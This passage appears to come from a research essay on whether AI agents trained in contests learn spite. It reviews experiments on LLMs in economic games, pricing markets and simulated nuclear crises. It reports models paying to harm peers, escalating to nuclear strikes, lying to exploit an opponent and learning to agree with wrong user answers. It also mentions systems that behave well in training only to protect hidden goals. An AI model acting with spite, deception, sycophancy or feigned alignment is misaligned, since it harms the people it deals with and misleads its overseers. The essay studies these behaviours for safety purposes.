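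Tasks with joint gains can distinguish an agent with k = 1 from one with k = 0. The agent with k = 1 would refuse a deal that gave it 4 points and its opponent 10, while the agent with k = 0 would accept and collect the 4 points. Training that rewarded each agent's own total would therefore reduce k. Training that rewarded an agent's score minus its opponent's would increase k, because accepting the deal would score −6 and refusing it would score 0.

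A trait can also spread without being what earns the reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a behaviour that an observer can identify from the output alone, it reduces to

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

Here s measures the trait in each output, ω is the factor by which a training step changes that output's probability, and Cov is their covariance, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. Suppose an agent needlessly harms its rival in 40% of its games. If a training step makes those games 1.15 times as likely and the others 0.9 times as likely, the rate of needless harm rises to 46%. It rises even if skilful play won the games and the harm merely accompanied it.

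Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a user's suggested answer, rewarding only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model eventually followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Agreeing with the user became more common because it often accompanied correct answers. Training on contests might make needless harm more common in the same way, but a higher rate of harm would not show that the model valued it.

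The model might instead learn to value the reward itself. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to suggest that more varied training makes this more likely. A system that wanted reward would compete hard in a contest but cooperate when cooperation earned more. To find out whether a system wants reward or wants to beat others, developers would need to give it a chance to harm a rival at some loss to itself, with no reward or later advantage for doing so.

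### Does competitive training affect cooperative tasks?

The clearest comparison comes from Yuan and colleagues, who trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by self-play. One version learned only two competitive games, noughts and crosses and a simple form of poker. Another also learned a small version of Hanabi, a card game in which the players share a score. The researchers then had the models answer mathematics and general knowledge questions in two systems, one where the agents worked together and one where they debated. The table shows average scores across seven tests.

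| Training | Cooperative system | Debate system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.14 | 72.45 |
| Competitive games only | 80.34 | 75.24 |
| Competitive and cooperative games | 82.15 | 75.96 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models need cooperative games to develop skills for cooperative work. But the model trained only on competitive games did slightly better in the cooperative system than the untrained model, so there is no sign that competitive training damaged its ability to work with others. The test also could not reveal spite, because the agents had no reason to accept a loss of their own to make a partner fail.

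Other results also concern skill. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Guertler and colleagues, 2025) found that zero-sum self-play improves language models' reasoning. In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026), models trained by competing on mathematics problems gained 18 and 33 percentage points on two coding tests.

There is some evidence that training can change how a model treats others in a new setting. In *You Only Align Once* (2026), a model trained to cooperate in one game stayed cooperative in a simulated economy where agents competed for resources and traded. *Social Priors* (2026) tested models in a trust game, in which a player can send some of its $10 to a partner who may return a larger sum. After prosocial training, one model sent an unfamiliar person $3.40 on average, compared with $1.10 after antisocial training and $2.30 before either. But when the models could see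 a record of ten exchanges in which the partner had reciprocated, the prosocial and antisocial versions both sent about $9, so evidence about a partner can apparently outweigh a disposition learned in training.

None of these experiments trains a model only in contests and then tests whether it will give up some of its own reward to harm a partner in an unrelated cooperative task. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes work, then unpublished, on a closely related question: whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games leads to spitefulness. The Cooperative AI Foundation has also given the center £74,344 to study whether a model is more likely to acquire a goal, such as spite, if its earlier training data contain more behaviour consistent with that goal.

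### Changing how systems train

Macé and colleagues suggest selecting agents on absolute rather than relative performance. In the earlier example, the attacker would then always lose a point by attacking. Selection would no longer reward spite directly, but it could still favor spite as a commitment, because the driver with k = 4 raises its own payoff by frightening its rival. It also wouldn't prevent selfishness, since the models trained on their own payoffs were selfish.

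They also suggest replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. Some safety methods need contests, though. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposing sides so a judge can find the flaws in each case. Developers could keep some contests and add cooperative tasks. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, adding a cooperative game improved results in both systems.

Third, developers could reward agents for benefiting others, for example by adding w points to an agent's reward for each point its rivals hold. With two agents, the 1-for-3 attack then changes the attacker's reward by 2 − 3w, which is negative once w exceeds 2/3. With three agents, w has to exceed only 1/6. Developers could also remove needless revenge from the human examples that a system imitates, and search for situations that provoke spite so that they can penalize it.

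The main objection is that a less spiteful agent may be easier to exploit. Piche and colleagues found a version of this problem when they rewarded agents for the total payoff of both players. These agents cooperated perfectly with one another, but agents trained on their own payoffs easily exploited them.

In reply, Macé and colleagues argue that removing spite would make an agent more exploitable only if others noticed the change and acted on it. Rivals may not know what the agent wants, or may already have committed to a strategy. Macé and colleagues also expect their proposals to matter most when developers have failed to give a system the goals they intended, in which case people have less reason to worry about others exploiting it. They judge the proposals only moderately more likely to help than to harm.

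The first part of this reply weakens one reason to worry about spite. If rivals can't tell whether an agent is spiteful, spite won't frighten them, so training is less likely to select it as a commitment device. If agents can inspect one another's programs, that kind of selection becomes a more serious concern, and so does the objection.

An agent can resist exploitation without being spiteful. Piche and colleagues trained agents with Advantage Alignment, a method that accounts for how an agent's actions affect its opponent's incentives. In the prisoner's dilemma, these agents cooperated until their partner defected, and cooperated again once their partner did. A new agent that trained against them in the coin game learned to cooperate, because it couldn't gain by cheating. When a new agent trained against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, it learned to exploit the model, sometimes by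 lying about which of them valued the coins more.

The method sometimes produced excessive retaliation. In a game of dividing hats, books and balls, a single defection could lead the agents to defect persistently. Macé and colleagues warn that such harsh punishment could become a wish to harm offenders, and say developers need better tests to tell spite from justified punishment.

Changes made early in training also may not last. If the motives a system learns first become its final goals, developers could reduce spite by keeping it out of early training, provided they can predict which motives will survive. If the final goals depend mainly on what the finished training process rewards, developers would need to change those rewards instead. Neither approach would work reliably on a system that already had other goals and behaved well in training only to protect them.

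## What experiments with language-model agents show

When a language model defects in a prisoner's dilemma, it is hard to tell why from the choice alone. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that wants more points defects to earn 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates. An agent that fears exploitation defects to earn 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. An agent told to win defects because it can't finish ahead any other way, and so does an agent that cares about the gap in scores for its own sake.

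A few experiments help narrow down why a model defects. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model played thirty rounds against an opponent with a fixed strategy. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers estimated what it believed about its opponent and how likely it was to defect. In one game, the estimated chance of defection rose sharply once the model had concluded that its opponent always cooperated. Either a wish for more points or a wish to be ahead can explain this, but fear can't, because such an opponent is harmless.

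A model's stated reasons are not much more help, because a model can mention a rival's payoff without giving it any weight. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes a Gemini model that defected after noting that it might otherwise get 0 points while its opponent got 5. The model then explained that defecting would maximize its own score.

Some defections may have no strategic motive, so a test of motives also has to rule out confusion. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, tested four small open models from the Qwen, Falcon, Granite and Gemma families. One of their games, Harmony, gives a player no reason to defect, since defecting lowers its own payoff and can only put it behind the other player. Yet when the models couldn't exchange messages, both Qwen players switched between cooperating and defecting every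 round in 591 of 600 games.

### Paying to lower a rival's score

A cleaner test would let an agent give up points to make its rival worse off. Suppose a lottery leaves A with 10 points and B with 14, and A can give up 1 point to destroy 3 of B's. The game then ends, B never learns what A did, and nobody has told A to win. Under Grieco's formula, giving up the point changes A's utility by −1 + 2k, so A does it only if k is above 1/2. If giving up 1 point destroyed 5 of B's, A would do it at any k above 1/4. Varying the number of points A can destroy therefore gives an estimate of k.

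In a second version, B can take 4 of A's points at the end if B still has at least 12. If A spends 1 point now, B is left with 11 and A avoids losing the 4, so even an agent with k = 0 should spend the point if it expects B to take them.

| A's motive | B can't attack later | B can attack later |
|---|---|---|
| Wants as many points as possible | Doesn't pay | Pays |
| Cares about the gap for its own sake (k above 1/2) | Pays | Pays |
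| Objects to destroying B's points | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |

Experimenters would need a few controls. They could start A with the lead, since an agent that only dislikes trailing would then stop paying. They could also let A pay for something that has no effect, which would identify agents that misunderstand the game. Using a lottery to give B its lead matters too, because A might want to punish B if B had gained the lead by treating A unfairly.

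Economists call experiments of this kind money-burning games. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) describes one in which human players could spend a token to destroy 5 tokens of someone else's bonus and gained nothing by doing so. The other people had earned their bonuses with a language model, and the researchers designed the game so that players would burn money mainly because they thought the bonuses were undeserved. The amount they burned is therefore a poor measure of k.

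Punishment games with language models have a similar problem. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model sees what three others put into a common pot and can anonymously pay 1 token to remove 3 from any of them. One prompt calls this punishment and another calls it deduction, although the payoffs are identical. Players in such games usually start with the same amount and share the pot equally, so the player who gives least ends up richest, and punishing that player also pulls down the leader.

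### Models that gave up points to stay ahead

Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) came closest to the clean test in *neuralFOMO*, which studied eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model chose among four options that gave points to itself and to a peer. It could change its choice after learning whether it was ahead or behind, and again after learning what the peer had supposedly chosen. The researchers ran 896 conversations for each of three sets of payoffs. The table shows one of these sets of payoffs and the values of k at which an agent would choose each option under Grieco's formula.

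| Option | Points for the model | Points for the peer | Chosen if k is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | below 0.2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.2 to 2 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 2 to 3 |
| D | −1 | −6 | above 3 |

With these payoffs, Llama 4 Maverick moved towards options that heavily penalized its peer, even when this reduced its own payoff. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B. With another set of payoffs, a Qwen model gave up 4 points to lower its peer's score after the peer had made an aggressive move. Grok 3 mini prioritized its own points.

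These choices are harder to interpret than the study suggests. In a set of payoffs meant to keep the gap constant, option A gave the model 5 points and its peer 7, while B gave the model 4 and its peer 2. The gap was not constant, because A left the model 2 points behind and B put it 2 points ahead. GPT-5 mini chose B, and its stated reason was that A would leave it worse off by comparison. Ramamoorthy and colleagues list this as an example of reasoning without envy, but under Grieco's formula the choice requires k above 1/4. They also call Mistral Small 3.2 cooperative for reliably choosing B, but describe the same choice by Claude 3.7 Sonnet as maximizing its relative advantage.

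The prompt also encouraged comparison by describing a 100-point evaluation and telling the models whether they were leading or lagging. A model might reasonably infer that the evaluator wanted it to finish ahead. No version of the game varied whether the peer could later use its points against the model, so the experiment can't distinguish a terminal concern with relative gains from an instrumental one.

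The researchers also gave questionnaires about envy to a partly different set of eight models. When asked directly, the models mostly denied being envious. But on a seven-point scale of how strongly they reacted to being outperformed, their average ratings ranged from 4.73 to 6.73. Gemini 2.0 Flash called it infuriating for a lesser model to surpass it. Because the answers depended so much on the form of the question, they are weak evidence of a lasting preference.

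### Aversion to inequality

An agent may care about a gap and still not want to lead. Economists often describe this with a formula by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

U = V − α max(W − V, 0) − β max(V − W, 0)

Here α is the weight on being behind and β the weight on being ahead. A positive β means the agent dislikes being ahead. Grieco's formula is the special case in which α = k and β = −k, so the agent likes being ahead.

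*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated these weights for Google's open model Gemma from its play in the ultimatum game. It found an α of about 0.45 and a β of about 0.54, whereas people usually put more weight on being behind (α) than on being ahead (β). With β above 0.5, an agent that is ahead would rather hand over points until both are level, which is nearly the opposite of wanting to lead. But the estimate of α fits Gemma's choices poorly, because it implies that Gemma would refuse any offer below about 24% of the sum, and Gemma accepted any positive offer.

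Psychologists use a related measure called social value orientation. A person makes six choices, each among nine ways of allocating money to themselves and someone else. As *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) explains, researchers average the two sides' amounts and compute

angle = arctan((other's average − 50)/(own average − 50))

Someone who averages 85 for themselves and 85 for the other person has an angle of 45° and counts as cooperative. If the other person's average is only 40, the angle is about −16°, which counts as competitive because it is below −12.04°. The measure suits the first version of the clean test because the other person can't retaliate. The paper uses it to condition models on an orientation, rather than to find out which orientation they have without such a prompt.

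A dislike of unfairness can also make an agent pay to hurt someone. *Outraged AI* (2025) compared people with GPT-3.5, o3-mini and two DeepSeek models on whether they would pay to punish unfair divisions. It concludes that the models gave emotion priority over cost. An agent that pays only after an unfair division has a different motive from one that would pay to reduce a lead its rival won in a lottery.

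### Estimating how much an agent values its rival's payoff

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, worked backwards from the choices of Gemini Pro agents to a formula that could have produced them. For two agents, it is

U = V + θW − (γ/2)(x − y)²

θ is the weight on the other agent's payoff, and γ penalizes a difference between the agents' actions, x and y. A relative-gains concern would appear as a negative θ, equal to −k/(1 + k) in Grieco's terms.

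In one of their games, two firms choose how much to produce, and each earns its output multiplied by 15 minus the total output. If both maximize their own profit, each produces 5 units and earns 25. If they maximize their joint profit, each produces 3.75 and earns about 28. Two firms with k = 1 would each produce 6 and earn 18, because each would accept a lower price to take sales from the other.

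Each agent started by producing 5 units. In the second round, one cut its output to 4, which implies a θ of 0.4. The other followed, and by the fifth round both produced 3.75. This implies a θ of 1, meaning that each agent behaved as if the other's profit mattered as much as its own.

The researchers then made one agent's opponent raise its output to 5.625. The agent responded with 5 units, although about 4.7 would have maximized its profit in that round. This choice reduced its own profit by about 0.1 and its opponent's by about 1.8. Yao and colleagues explain it as retaliation through γ, with θ at zero. But a θ of −0.11, or a k of about 0.125, fits the choice equally well, because a single output can't determine two weights. The agent went back to 3.75 when the opponent cut its output, which supports their explanation.

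The last round is more informative because the agent can no longer benefit from retaliation or reputation. It produced exactly the amount that maximized its own profit. If it had cared about the gap for its own sake, it would have produced more. This suggests that k was zero in that game and that the agent's earlier generosity was a means to future profit.

The agents' cooperation depended heavily on the prompt. When told to consider only the current round, they settled on the selfish outcome. In a second game, about sharing a resource, they were told that everyone would profit if all lowered their bids, advised to signal a wish to cooperate, and instructed to punish anyone who exploited them. A positive θ after such advice may reflect the advice more than the model's own tendencies.

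### Differences between developers and generations

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 51,906 trials across 38 games. All of the models scored between 0.28 and 0.38 on an index of competitiveness, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

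Cooperation rates rose with newer versions in some model lines and fell in others. Among OpenAI's smaller models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. Results from one generation are therefore a poor predictor of the next, and developers have released newer models since this study.

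GPT-5 Nano defected almost constantly, but a model trying only to maximize its own points could play the same way, so this doesn't show that it was trying to beat its partners. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time through round nine, then never in round ten. That pattern fits an agent that cooperates to earn future cooperation, and fits equally well whether the agent is trying to maximize its points or its lead.

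Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth and last round, when defecting would have raised its own score and improved its position relative to its partner. Neither self-interest nor concern for relative gains (a positive k) can explain this. The model may value its partner's payoff, or it may not take into account that its partner cannot retaliate after the last round. Affonso could not rule out the second explanation.

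### The effects of payoff scale and language

Multiplying every payoff by ten should not change how an agent plays. Its own payoff and the gap between the players' payoffs both grow tenfold, so Grieco's formula ranks the outcomes in the same order for any k. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, using a prisoner's dilemma in which players try to keep their penalties low. Each of five models played copies of itself with the penalties multiplied by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. The researchers ran 10,000 ten-round games in five languages.

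| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest cooperation rate at any scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Grok 4.20 would look like a defector in tests that used only tiny penalties and like a cooperator in tests that used larger ones. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) had used the same method on three older models. The newer experiment does not identify the cause of this difference. The models may, for example, have reacted to the decimal points in small payoffs rather than to the size of the payoffs.

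Within every model, the effect of scale was about twice as large in some languages as in others. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties and then told the models to maximize a reward, so Han and colleagues do not attribute these differences to language or culture alone.

Each prompt also told the model either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. Claude and Gemini did the opposite at larger scales, while Qwen and Grok cooperated more when told they were selfish at every scale. The difference for Qwen was 91 percentage points at the smallest scales and 68 at the others. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model told it is selfish will act selfishly.

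These results make it risky to estimate k from one prompt. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes varying the wording of the persona, the rules and the record of past moves while keeping the game the same. If an estimate of k changes sign when someone rewords the rules, it describes the combination of model and prompt rather than the model alone.

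### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence*, a February 2026 study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, provides the most direct comparison with theories of states. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One power had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

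In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced what it intended to do. Both models then chose their actions simultaneously, and could depart from what they had announced. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Territory moved towards the side that escalated further, and a lead of 5 units won the game. Nuclear actions also carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that made them more extreme.

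Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The table leaves out games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint in games without a deadline, even as it lost territory, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with one. In one game over mineral deposits, it was behind on the fifteenth and last turn. It reasoned that it would lose everything unless it gained territory immediately, so it chose a limited nuclear strike, and it won.

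GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, but the accident rule twice escalated a lesser action it had chosen to all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, uses these counts to question reporting on the study. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) also responds to the alarming headlines about such experiments.

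Payne interprets GPT-5.2's losses partly through realism. The historian E. H. Carr criticized liberals for assuming others would reciprocate their restraint, and Payne sees the same mistake in GPT-5.2's play. He also says its record without deadlines confirms Mearsheimer's prediction that those who pursue relative gains will exploit those who show restraint. But he thinks other results count against structural realism. GPT-5.2 had more nuclear power than its opponents in the games it lost, and its behaviour changed between conditions even though its capabilities did not.

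The rules weaken the realist interpretation because they already made relative position the goal. Payne says territory represents any contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A model that showed restraint lost territory under the rules and gained nothing else that counted towards victory. Play in such a zero-sum contest can't reveal an agent's k, so the models could not have shown a preference for absolute gains over relative ones.

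The deadline games went further and rewarded only rank. Under the prompt for the contest over minerals, the winner would take everything. A side that was behind on the last turn therefore had reason to gamble, no matter how much damage that caused. GPT-5.2's strike was a sensible way to pursue the goal in its prompt, and an agent with k = 0 could have chosen it.

The prompts also supplied the other motives. According to one, whoever struck first would probably survive and hesitation meant annihilation, so even an agent with no interest in winning had a reason to attack. In others, allies would desert a leader who looked weak. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, but in these scenarios conceding meant losing territory and credibility for nothing in return.

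The effect of deadlines is also uncertain. GPT-5.2 won six of its twelve games against other models but lost all four that had no deadline. If deadlines made no difference, there would be about a 3% chance that those four games would all be among its six losses. But the scenarios also differed. Games without deadlines concerned alliances and shifts in power, while those with deadlines included threats of invasion and regime change. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the two influences. Other research gives reason for caution about single prompts. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites findings that rewording a crisis, or just rerunning it, changes what models decide, and that some models recommend nuclear strikes far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

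A small change to the simulation would make it a test of relative-gains concerns. Researchers could offer the two states a trade agreement worth 4 units of income to one and 10 to the other, tell each model to maximize its own state's income, and declare no winner. They could let the richer state attack later in some games but not in others.

### Telling an agent to compete

Companies may give AI agents a relative goal without meaning to. Suppose a pricing agent can choose a price that earns it $100 and its rival $80, or a lower price that earns it $90 and its rival $50. An agent told to maximize total profit should choose the first, but one told to protect the company's competitive position might choose the second, because its lead would grow from $20 to $40. An observer who saw the second choice without knowing the instructions would infer a k above 1/2.

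The phrase "competitive position" is also ambiguous, since it might mean being ahead of the rival today or being able to earn more in later years. An agent that accepts $90 now because it hopes to drive its rival out of business has an instrumental concern. An experimenter could distinguish the two by telling the agent that the market will close after this sale. An agent that still chose the lower price would be treating the lead itself as its assignment.

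Existing pricing experiments often change too many things at once for such a comparison. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) uses three prompts. The agent's task under one prompt is to choose prices that perform well for its product, while its top priority under the other two is long-run profit. The third prompt also permits aggressive experiments and includes a hint that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. An agent that undercuts its rival under the third prompt may simply be following that hint.

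*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with two versions that the researchers had trained further, in a simulated market with two sellers. One version learned to maximize its own payoff. The other learned to weigh its own payoff against what would happen if everyone acted as it did. The original model set prices close to a monopolist's when prompts leaned towards collusion, and modestly above the competitive level when they stressed competition. Under the competitive prompts, the moral version set prices well below that level. Someone who saw only those low prices might suspect the model of trying to hurt its rival, although the researchers had trained it to follow a moral rule.

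Low profits under competition don't show that a model sacrificed profit to harm a rival. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), twelve models running simulated vending businesses earned an average of $3,076 when operating alone and $1,447 when competing. Rivals can take each other's customers and force prices down even if neither cares about the gap between their profits.

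Instructions can also suppress a concern. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) gave models three objectives, all of which told them to maximize their own final score. One also told them that they had no wish to deceive their opponent or harm its performance, and another allowed deception wherever it helped. Comparing results under such prompts can show how readily a model adopts an aim. Researchers also need a neutral prompt to learn whether the model would pursue that aim unasked, and several wordings of each prompt to check that one unusual phrase isn't responsible for the result.

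### From prompted games to lasting goals

Prompted games are fairly good evidence about agents that also get their goals from prompts. A company that tells a pricing agent to beat a competitor does much the same thing as an experimenter who tells a model to win. Even so, the company should test the agent with its own prices and in its own language, because cooperation changed so much in the experiment by Han and colleagues.

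The games are weaker evidence about an agent that keeps a goal for months. A model told that it leads a nuclear power loses nothing when its imaginary cities are destroyed, and it may write what it expects such a leader to say. This could make it look more aggressive than it would be if it had something of its own at risk. The games could also make agents look too trusting. An agent with a long project and its own computing time would have something a rival could take, and most of these games leave out this instrumental reason to worry.

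A more relevant experiment could give two agents separate research projects and a budget of computing time that carries over from week to week. Each agent could give up one hour of its own time to destroy three of the other's. In some runs the agents could interfere with each other's work, and in others the experimenters would isolate them completely and let them verify the isolation. If an agent kept destroying an isolated rival's hours at the expense of its own project, across many prompt wordings and with no instruction to compete, a terminal concern for relative gains would be a plausible explanation. If it did so only when the rival could interfere, isolating the two would be enough to let them cooperate.
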